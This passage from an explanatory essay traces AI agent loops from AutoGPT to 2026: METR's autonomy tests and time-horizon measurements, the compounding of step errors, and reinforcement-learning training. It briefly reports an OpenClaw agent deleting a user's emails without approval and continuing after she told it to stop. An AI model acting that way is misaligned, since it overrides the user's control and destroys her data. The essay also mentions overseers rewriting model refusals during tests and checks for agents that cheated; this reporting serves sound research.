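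Sometimes the fault in the scaffold was trivial. Wu and colleagues also gave AutoGPT, running on GPT-4, two hard competition maths problems, with three tries at each. It failed all six times. The model wrote code to calculate the answer but left out the instruction to print it, so the code returned nothing. Their own system, also on GPT-4, got five out of six. The test was very small, and Wu and colleagues were comparing their product with its rivals. A developer could probably have fixed the mistake with one extra line in the prompt, and a more capable model might have corrected the code without being told when it returned no output.

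### Practical tasks on a real computer

The tasks in GAIA and the simulated environments had clear answers, which real errands often lack. The best early evidence on such errands comes from ARC Evals, now METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In 2023 its staff wanted to know how close agents were to surviving without human help, by earning money, renting computers, running copies of themselves and adapting when a plan failed. They built agents "along the lines of Auto-GPT" and gave them 12 tasks that they thought any system capable of this should find manageable.

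Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The easiest task was to find information in some files. Others involved looking up a fact online or learning to use an unfamiliar web service. The hardest combined online research, accounts with several services and a lot of technical work, and a single attempt could take more than a hundred actions.

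The authors tested four agents:

- the released version of GPT-4 in a plain scaffold, which could think aloud and type commands into a terminal
- the same model in a fuller scaffold, which could also browse the web and hand subtasks to fresh copies of itself
- a pre-release version of GPT-4 in nearly the same full scaffold
- Anthropic's Claude in a similar full scaffold

Each of the four agents tried each of the 12 tasks once, for 48 runs. Nine runs succeeded and three partly succeeded. All four agents found the information in the files, and the other five successes were on three more of the simpler tasks. No agent completed any of the remaining eight tasks. According to Kinniment and colleagues, the agents could often propose a plausible plan and carry out many of its steps, but they consistently failed to overcome difficulties they met along the way.

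The released GPT-4 completed four tasks in the full scaffold, while the pre-release version completed only one. OpenAI had trained the released version further to make it more helpful and less harmful, not specifically to make it a better agent. It also had a larger context window in this test, so the extra training may not explain the whole difference. The released GPT-4 completed two tasks in the plain scaffold, so the full scaffold's additional tools seem to have helped as well. There were too few successes to tell which of these factors mattered more.

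A person watched every run, mainly for safety. The overseer checked actions that would affect the outside world, sometimes simulated their results, and worked around faults in the tools. When a model refused to do a task, the overseer changed the refusal into a statement that the model would make a plan. The overseers didn't supply solutions, but if anything, these agents had more help than one running unattended.

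The scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers developed their browsing tool partly on two of the 12 tasks, although they doubted that this made much difference overall. The scores could also be too low, because nobody had trained the models for this kind of work and the scaffolds were simple. The researchers warned that better scaffolding or a little fine-tuning might quickly improve the results, and that their test did not establish an upper limit on what GPT-4 could do.

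An independent programmer soon repeated most of the test with a new GPT-4 agent that could run terminal commands and control an ordinary web browser. The programmer spent two or three hours improving the agent's prompt while working through the test tasks. The new agent completed all four tasks that any of the original agents had completed, plus a fifth, and partly completed another. It did slightly worse on one of the technical tasks. The programmer skipped the three hardest tasks, expecting certain failure. The results support the warning that the scaffold made a difference, but a few hours of work on it did not bring GPT-4 close to completing the harder half of the tasks.

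### Where the loop did help

The most consistent result across the tests was that the agents rarely completed longer tasks. AutoGPT could answer some GAIA questions that took a handful of steps and almost none that took more, and the agents in the ARC Evals pilot finished only the easiest jobs. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since results differed widely in both studies that changed the model but kept the loop nearly the same.

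Within those limits, the loop was useful wherever a task required action, since a model that can only write text can't search a folder or buy a storage box. With the loop around it, GPT-4 won almost half of the ALFWorld games and beat a small model that researchers had trained specially for them. On WebShop, GPT-4 bought the right item about as often as the trained model but made fewer wrong purchases. The trained model always bought something and was right 23% of the time. GPT-4 bought something in 68% of cases, and 35% of its purchases were right. Most shoppers would prefer GPT-4, since a wrong purchase is usually worse than none.

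AutoGPT's extra correct answers at Level 1 of GAIA presumably came largely from its access to the web. But when a person chose suitable plugins for GPT-4, it answered about twice as many Level 1 questions correctly as AutoGPT did, and took about 40 seconds per question instead of nearly eight minutes. Mialon and colleagues judged that this kind of collaboration gave the best balance of score and time then available.

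## Why did the loops break down?

Seeing how an agent failed requires a transcript, since success rates show only how often it did. On 23 April 2023 Dan Corin described four AutoGPT runs in a blog post called *Auto-GPT*. He had installed and tried the program twice before.

Corin began by giving the agent goals about managing an investment portfolio. It searched Google for the state of the financial market, searched again for the best-performing stocks and funds, and found a Forbes article. Then it tried to download that article over and over. When Corin asked it to find some mutual funds worth buying, it went back to the Forbes article.

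Corin restarted the agent with the same goals. This time the model wrote a sensible plan to analyse the portfolio, decide what needed changing, choose investments, make the trades and keep reviewing the results. It then chose the command `do_nothing`. When Corin asked it to find some stocks worth investing in, the model repeated the plan word for word and chose `do_nothing` again.

Next he asked for a dinner party plan with three appetisers, two main courses, two desserts and a shopping list. The agent found an article about recipes and checked it for appetisers that were easy to prepare and could be made in advance, although he hadn't asked for either. The article didn't answer the question, and the agent never moved on.

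Finally, Corin asked for one simple, healthy recipe, saved to a file. AutoGPT's browsing command took a web address and a question and returned an answer. The agent tried it on a Food Network page of quick and simple recipes, and got back the answer that the text had no information on finding a simple and healthy recipe. After a few more tries on the same site, the agent recommended a Tuscan vegetable soup, with a link that didn't work. Corin found a similar recipe at another address, but he couldn't tell whether the site had moved the page or the model had made up the link.

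Corin doesn't say which model he used. AutoGPT's default that month was GPT-3.5, so these may not be GPT-4's mistakes.

### The failures and their remedies

Users often complained that AutoGPT got stuck in loops. Xiao cited tweets about agents that were still looping after a whole night. He compared AutoGPT's commands to a very simple programming language in which GPT had to write a solution to the user's problem. He put about equal blame on the scaffold, which he thought had too few commands, and on GPT-4, which he thought wasn't good enough at breaking problems into pieces that those commands could handle.

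METR, formerly ARC Evals, later counted failures of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, and assigned each run one main cause. The GPT-4 version dated from November 2023 and ran in a simple loop that METR built.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
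|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 got stuck repeating itself in more than a third of its failures, and o1 hardly ever did. The change of model may not explain all of the difference, because METR also gave o1 a different scaffold. GPT-4's scaffold prompted the model for one command and ran it. The scaffold for o1 prompted the model for six possible commands, had it score each one twice, and ran the one with the best average. That procedure could filter out some repeated commands even without a better model.

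Two runs in the same scaffold make a cleaner comparison, although they are only anecdotes. On a task that involved fixing Python code, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash, couldn't work out the resulting errors despite many attempts, and gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first added code in the wrong place and botched several repairs, but then it switched to rewriting the whole file, which worked.

A larger context window didn't stop the looping. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a context window of 128,000 tokens, 32 times the limit in AutoGPT's April code, so the failed commands were probably still in the prompt when the model repeated them. Their presence may even have encouraged the repetition. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why agents built on small models repeat a command that has just failed. It cites an earlier finding that the more often a sentence appears in the context,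 the more likely a model is to write it again. Its remedy is to use software that prevents the model from writing the failed command.

AutoGPT's developers could have added a crude version of this in 2023, such as Reflexion's check for repeated actions. It would have got Corin's agent away from the Forbes article, but the model would still have had to generate a better next step. Repetition is the most disputed case because a scaffold can stop it without ensuring that the agent makes progress.

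Planning without acting has a similar mixture of causes. The developers could easily have deleted `do_nothing` from the list of commands. They could also have added commands that fitted the plan better, since AutoGPT had none for reading an investment account or trading shares. But it did have a search command, and a better model would have used it to look up what Corin had just asked for.

Agents could also lose track of a task as the context filled up. Every AutoGPT prompt included the user's goals, but the record of progress towards them could disappear. If a finished search had dropped out of the recent history and the memory system didn't retrieve it, the model might repeat the search. Model developers helped a lot with this by lengthening context windows. A scaffold could have partly solved the problem by keeping a short list of completed work. Neither would have prevented the dinner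 party failure, where the agent replaced its goal with a narrower one after only a few steps.

Malformed commands are the least disputed case. In METR's tests, davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, still wrote commands in the wrong format after being reminded of the correct one. Programmers first dealt with this by adding repair functions to the scaffold, as in AutoGPT. Then in June 2023 OpenAI released versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 trained to reply with a command's name and arguments in JSON, a feature known as function calling. Software can also force a valid reply by blocking any token that would break the format as the model writes. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the best models generally used their tools without trouble.

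Inventing results was mainly a weakness of the models, and it has lasted longer. In one METR task, agents were told they could read about a web service in a local file, but they usually guessed at the service's addresses and opened the file only after getting an error. A scaffold can easily catch some invented results. For example, AutoGPT could have opened the soup link before recommending it. But a programmer has to know in advance what needs checking, which is hard when the program accepts any goal.

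The most damaging failure was not detecting that a step had gone wrong, because an agent can't fix an error it hasn't detected. GPT-3.5 ended most of its ALFWorld games early and won very few. Even o1 abandoned the task too early in half of its failed runs, a category that includes submitting work without checking it. Tools help when they return a clear pass or fail result, as software tests do. On tasks without one, every model that Kwa and colleagues tested often had difficulty telling whether its solution was correct. Programmers can build good checks for code, but the model has to judge a market research report itself.

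### How small error rates add up

These failures would have mattered less if the tasks had been short. Call the probability that an agent takes one step correctly its *step reliability*, p. Suppose that the steps are independent, so that an error at one step doesn't change the odds at the next. Suppose also that a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of n steps with probability

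p × p × … × p = pⁿ

| Step reliability | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 693 |

An agent that got 19 out of 20 steps right would look competent to anyone watching, but it would finish only one in thirteen of the 50-step tasks that Xiao described.

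The last column comes from setting pⁿ equal to one half and solving for n:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is very close to −(1 − p), so n is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p). The length of task an agent can handle is therefore inversely proportional to its error rate. Raising p from 95% to 99% adds only four percentage points, but it cuts the error rate by a factor of five, so the agent can handle tasks five times as long. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point and lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

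*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to explain why short-question tests can be misleading. A model's score on such a test may rise only from 99% to 99.5%, which looks like slowing progress, while the length of task it can complete doubles.

Real agents sometimes repair their mistakes. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its errors, its effective step reliability is

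p + (1 − p) × r

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, the per-step success rate is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. The agent still makes mistakes as often as before, but its success rate over 50 steps rises from 7.7% to 60.5%. In general, recovery multiplies the length of task an agent can handle by about 1 / (1 − r), which is five in this example.

An agent has to notice an error before it can fix it, so r is the share of errors it notices multiplied by the share of those that it fixes. If an agent notices 90% of its errors and fixes 90% of those, it repairs 81% of them. If it notices only half of its errors, it can repair at most half of them, which at most doubles its range.

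AutoGPT's scores on GAIA allow a rough test of the formula. It answered 14.4% of the Level 1 questions correctly, and these typically take about five steps. If a single error ruined an answer, AutoGPT got each step right about 68% of the time (the fifth root of 0.144). At that rate, it should answer 2% of ten-step questions correctly, and more of the shorter ones. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps, so the formula predicts at least five correct answers out of 245, but AutoGPT got only one. Bad luck may explain part of the gap, but Level 2 questions also need more tools, so the individual steps were probably harder.

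### Does an agent have a half-life?

METR's data allow a much better test. Its researchers ran AI agents on 170 tasks, most of them in software. They timed skilled people on many of these tasks and estimated times for some of the others. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that the results roughly fitted a simple rule, in which an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. The formula is pⁿ again, with n counting minutes of human work instead of steps.

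Under this rule each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If T is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. By the same rule, an agent should succeed on 80% of tasks about a third as long as its half-life (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), 90% of tasks a seventh as long, and 99% of tasks a seventieth as long.

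METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of 15 minutes. The rule predicts 19 minutes for 80% success, which is within the uncertainty of the data. It also implies that the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of less than a minute.

Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks. If their risk of failure per minute had been constant, they should have completed about 6% of the twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

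He acknowledged the limits of the analysis. He had compared the curves by eye, without a formal statistical test. The tasks all came from one collection and were scored automatically, and nobody knew whether the pattern held for other kinds of work.

In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that allowed the risk to rise or fall as a task went on. The formula becomes

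0.5^((t/T)^k)

where k = 1 means a constant risk and anything lower means a falling one. For AI agents k came out at around 0.6, and for people at about 0.37. With k = 0.6, an agent completes 35% of tasks twice as long as its half-life instead of 25%. On tasks half as long it completes 63% instead of 71%. Compared with the constant rule, agents are better at long tasks and less dependable on short ones.

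*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that data of this kind can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail after surviving the early steps, because every point on the curve comes from different tasks. Suppose an agent never fails a step on half of its tasks and has a step reliability of 90% on the other half. It will complete 67% of its ten-step tasks and 50% of its fifty-step tasks. Someone looking at the averages would think that it rarely failed after the tenth step, but its risk is constant within every task. The completion rate levels off near 50% because the agent never fails the easy half.

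The same example shows how inaccurate the basic formula can be. This agent's steps succeed 95% of the time on average, so pⁿ gives a 7.7% chance of completing fifty steps. The actual rate is 50%, because all the errors occur in the hard tasks.

### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Errors could also depend on one another within a task. To test this, Sinha and colleagues used a task that required no planning or background knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number. On every turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, got the total wrong within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

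Part of the decline came from the conversation getting longer. To test whether the models' own mistakes also mattered, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to include wrong answers in some of the earlier turns. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, and the largest were almost perfect after 100 turns when the history contained no errors. But planted errors still made them less accurate. A model trained to predict what comes next is likely to continue a history full of wrong answers with more wrong answers.

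The exceptions were "thinking" models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering. Their accuracy stayed steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The training may have taught them to pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Or they may have benefited from starting each turn without their earlier reasoning, which the history left out. The study didn't include GPT-4, but it was probably vulnerable because it was not a thinking model.

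Because adding numbers is very different from using a web browser, Sinha and colleagues also examined failed agent benchmark runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These are rough estimates, since it is often a matter of opinion which step of a real task was wrong and why.

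Wang, An and colleagues (2026) also used ALFWorld for a controlled experiment, in *The Cost of Failure*. They first looked at ordinary games played by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It won 40% of the games in which it made no invalid moves, and 7% of those in which failed moves and error messages filled at least 40% of the history. Hard games produce both errors and losses, so this gap doesn't show how much harm the errors did. To measure that, they stopped games partway through and added up to three failed moves to the history, without changing the game itself. Three failed moves lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it by nearly 6. About two-thirds of the harm therefore came from the longer history, and the failures themselves added a modest amount.

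A longer task can also make its early steps harder. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B 24-step and 48-step chains of simple sums in which each answer fed into the next. The first 24 steps were identical. The model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when it continued to 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. A second open model showed a larger effect with chains of 48 and 96 steps. These were small models doing arithmetic, but the result suggests that a long task may not behave like several short ones in a row.

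Some remedies are simple changes to the scaffold. When Zhao gave the model the correct answer to step 24 and asked for the second half as a new task, its error rate fell back to that of a short chain. Sinha and colleagues improved results by showing the model only its most recent turns, which is enough for adding numbers because the running total is all the model needs from earlier turns. AutoGPT's small prompt limit had much the same effect by accident, but it also did harm, because an agent doing research has to know which articles it has already read.

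Telling the model to check its own work, as AutoGPT's prompt did, is less promising. Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify their running totals on every turn. The Gemma models with written reasoning did better at first, but the extra text made them run out of context sooner. The thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks.

The formula's other assumption, that any error is fatal, is too pessimistic. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents or worked across several applications, and identified 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without help, often within a few steps. The recovery rate ranged from about a third to two-thirds, depending on the model and the kind of task. In one run, an agent booking a flight typed its departure airport into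 the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake a step later and went back to the airline's site.

A recovery rate of 52% is well short of the 80% in the earlier example, but it would still turn a step reliability of 95% into an effective 97.6% and raise the success rate over 50 steps from 7.7% to about 30%. This probably overstates the benefit, since some of the errors that Duan and colleagues counted might have done no harm if left unfixed. They also studied much newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4 probably recovered less often in 2023, given how many of its failed runs at METR ended with it repeating the same command.

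## When did such loops start to work, and what had changed in the models?

METR, which tested Auto-GPT-like agents in 2023, has the best record of when agent loops began to work. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about five minutes. The best public model had reached about an hour by March 2025, and by November 2026 the best were at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. Nearly all the tasks are software work, so the figures are a poor guide to how well agents can do other things, such as plan a dinner party or manage investments.

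### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and try to finish each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow person can't distort much. It then runs the model in an agent loop six times on every task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Software scores the results, and people check any runs in which the agent may have cheated.

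Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, T is the model's time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = T / 4^(1/b), the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, imply that b is very close to 1. If b is 1, a model completes a third of tasks twice as long as its time horizon and a fifth of those four times as long.

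The time horizon measures how hard a task is, and the agent's own running time is usually several times shorter. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its results varied a lot between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So if GPT-5 failed at a two-hour job, running it again would often have wasted money.

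METR times people who have never seen the project, and compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would be faster, so a two-hour task on this scale might take the person who normally does it much less time.

### From five minutes to 27 hours

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes | original set |
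| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour | original set |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | original set |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | original set |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | enlarged set |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours | new, harder tasks |

From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the time horizon doubled roughly every six or seven months. Growth has since sped up. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

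METR had to keep changing the test because the models were becoming too capable for it. In January 2026 it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which was still not many. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 older models on the new set, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 and a half hours, then corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the figure as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the number literally. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November report introduced the harder tasks.

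GPT-4's five minutes and the newest models' 27 hours therefore come from different tests. The ratio between them is over 300, but the true figure could easily be half or double that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size could lower the 27 hours to 12 or raise it to 62, both still far longer than five minutes.

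It is harder to say when the loops became useful. METR's test is too noisy to separate models released close together, as *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues at length. The margins of error for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, overlap substantially, although the newer model was obviously more capable in use. METR's scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

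GPT-4 was near the bottom of that flat stretch. A model only moderately better could get through most of it and handle jobs several times as long. This may be why coding agents seemed to improve abruptly during 2024.

Andrej Karpathy had called the 2023 programs the next frontier of prompt engineering, but in October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents still couldn't do the work of an employee or intern, and that fixing this would take about a decade. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically started to work in December 2025. This is one programmer's impression, but it fits METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Loops seem to have become useful for short programming jobs in 2024, for jobs of about an hour in early 2025, and for jobs of most of a day in the winter of 2025–26.

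### What changed in the models

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, opened his 2025 article *How a big shift in training LLMs led to a capability explosion* with the disappointment of BabyAGI and AutoGPT. He attributed the later success of agents mainly to a move from training models by imitation towards training them by trial and error.

Stéphane Ross, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to steer a kart in a racing game by copying his own driving. Ross drove well, so his recordings rarely showed a kart near the edge of the track. When the network made a small mistake and drifted there, it had no example to follow, and it made bigger mistakes until it left the road. Ross then let the network drive while he supplied the correct steering. This gave it examples of how to recover from its own errors, and it did much better.

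Pretraining, the main training run on a huge amount of text, is imitation of this kind. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, told Understanding AI that a model straight out of pretraining is mostly an autocomplete. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 further using human ratings, but mainly to give good replies in conversation. AutoGPT put GPT-4 in a situation more like the edge of the track, with a history full of its own failed commands. Training on such situations should help an agent repair a larger share of its errors, which matters because small error rates compound over a long task.

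Several things about the models changed between 2023 and 2026, and researchers have measured some of them much better than others.

Most people expected more pretraining to make agents work. In early 2023 they commonly assumed that OpenAI would train a model far larger than GPT-4 and dramatically more capable. By December 2024 this looked doubtful. OpenAI had trained a large model called Orion but had not released it as GPT-5, and Anthropic had held back Claude 3.5 Opus. Lee, in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, took this as strong evidence that neither model was very impressive. OpenAI released Orion two months later as GPT-4.5. Pretraining still improved, through better data as well as more computing power, but we can only infer how much it contributed to the progress in agents. It may have contributed more than Orion suggests, because training by trial and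 error can only reward a good move if the model already makes it occasionally.

GPT-4's context window grew from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in its first year, but models didn't use all of the extra space well. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and several documents, one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document was near the beginning or the end. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5 could do worse than with no documents at all.

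Later training dealt with part of this. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, to summarize its own history when the context window was nearly full and continue from the summary. AutoGPT's scaffold had dropped old messages purely because they didn't fit. A model that selects what to keep should lose track of a task less often, but any estimate of how much this adds to the time horizon is again an inference.

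The gain from training models to write valid commands is easier to measure. In August 2024 OpenAI tested its models on complicated JSON templates. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 followed them less than 40% of the time, while a new version of GPT-4o, trained for the purpose, followed them 93% of the time. Blocking invalid tokens during generation raised this to 100%. AutoGPT's function for repairing JSON, `fix_json_using_multiple_techniques`, had become unnecessary. These changes removed one cause of failure but did not make the model any better at choosing its next step.

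Developers used *reinforcement learning* to improve that choice. A model attempts a problem many times, and the training makes the more successful attempts more likely. In his summary of the year, quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy described this kind of training, with rewards that software can verify automatically, as a major new stage in building a model. He thought that models trained on maths and code puzzles had learned strategies that look like reasoning to people, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps.

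DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the clearest account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and software checks each final answer. If r is the reward for one solution, the training uses

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

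This method doesn't require anyone to show the model how to reason. DeepSeek applied it to a pretrained model without first giving it worked examples, and the model's score on a difficult American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The pretrained model was the same in both cases, so the rise directly measures the effect of the extra training. As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions and more often went back to check an earlier step. The training rewarded this checking whenever it led to a right answer, whereas AutoGPT had relied on a prompt requesting self-criticism, which got the response "None".

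Reasoning models also cost more to run, because they write much more text before they answer. Part of their advantage comes from this extra work on each problem.

*Agentic reinforcement learning* applies the same idea to whole tasks. During training, the model works inside an agent loop, perhaps for dozens of steps. Software then checks the outcome, for example by running a program's tests, and the reward applies to the model's choices throughout the run. A model trained this way has had a lot of practice with error messages and failed attempts. OpenAI said it trained codex-1, the model behind its 2025 coding agent, on real programming tasks so that it would keep running the tests until they passed.

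Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, measured the effect of this training on Kimi-Researcher, a web research agent that searches, browses pages and runs code. In June 2025 Moonshot reported that the agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, had risen from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely because of the training. Moonshot had an incentive to choose a test that flattered its own product, but a gain this large is hard to dismiss.

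These measurements don't fully explain the rise from five minutes to 27 hours. They cover different models and different tests, and no developer has published a breakdown for the models at the top of METR's chart. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. These are the improvements the training ought to produce, but this doesn't show how much each kind of training contributed. METR also used different scaffolds for different models.

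Several improvements were probably building on one another, and reinforcement learning was an important one. Time horizons began doubling faster as reasoning models arrived, which suggests that reinforcement learning contributed. But Greenblatt had thought that a big increase in this training might raise time horizons to eight hours by August 2025. Developers did increase it greatly, and GPT-5's time horizon was only a little over two hours. Progress that year was faster than before, but there was no very large jump.

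### The old design returns

Once the models had improved, programmers went back to putting them in very simple loops. Geoffrey Huntley, an Australian software developer, published one in July 2025 and named it Ralph, after the dim but cheerful Ralph Wiggum in *The Simpsons*. In its simplest form it is one line:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude ; done
```

Ralph starts a coding agent, gives it the instructions in a file, waits for it to finish, and repeats this forever. The coding agent already has its own agent loop, so Ralph adds a second loop around it. Each restart clears the conversation. Only the project's files carry over, including the code and a written plan that the agent updates as it goes.

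The plan file does much the same job as BabyAGI's task list, and restarting with the same prompt is as crude as the 2023 loops. But Ralph works on one software project at a time, and Huntley relied on the compiler and the tests to reject bad work. If the agent breaks something, the next run starts with an error message describing the problem. Without good tests, Ralph can keep adding bad code all night.

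At a hackathon in August 2025, a small team used loops like this to translate programs into other programming languages and toolkits. The agents made about 1,100 code changes overnight and cost a little under $800, about the price of 55 small AutoGPT tasks by Xiao's estimate. Most of the translations worked, but some had to be finished by hand. One agent noticed it was stuck in an infinite loop, a problem AutoGPT also had, and shut itself down.

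Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, has a narrower goal. A coding agent tries to improve a small program that trains a language model. In outline:

```
repeat forever:
    change train.py to try one idea
    train the model for five minutes
    measure its error on text kept out of training
    if the error fell: keep the change
    otherwise:         restore the previous version
    write the result in a log
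```

As with AutoGPT, the agent chooses its own next step, and the prompt tells it to continue without asking the user. But it can change only one file, and it can't change the scoring code. A bad idea takes five minutes to test and is then discarded, so one error doesn't ruin the run. The loop was worth running even though nearly all of the ideas failed. After about two days and some 700 experiments, Karpathy reported around 20 changes that also helped a larger model and together cut its training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

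OpenClaw is much closer to the original AutoGPT. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 under another name, and it passed 100,000 GitHub stars in late January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can browse the web, handle files and send email. It stores its memories as ordinary text files and, by default, starts on its own every half hour to check whether anything needs doing.

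| | AutoGPT, April 2023 | Ralph | autoresearch | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Anything the user types | One software project | A lower error score | Anything the user types |
| What carries over | Recent messages and stored memories | Project files | One program and a log of results | Messages and text files |
| Automatic check | None | Compiler and tests, if there are any | A score after every experiment | None for most errands |
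| Cost of a bad step | May derail the run | The next run may repair it | About five minutes | Depends on what the agent can access |

The lack of a check has already caused trouble. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the program had to condense its history and lost the instruction to wait for approval. The agent began deleting emails and continued after she messaged it to stop, so she had to run to her computer. AutoGPT's agents forgot which articles they had read. OpenClaw's model was far better, but a similar lapse did more damage because the agent could do more.

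### Agents outside programming

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that agents might join the workforce within months. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, wrote in *Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025*, an essay for *The New Yorker*, that agents had become good at programming but were still largely absent from other work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT's agent spent 14 minutes trying to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website.

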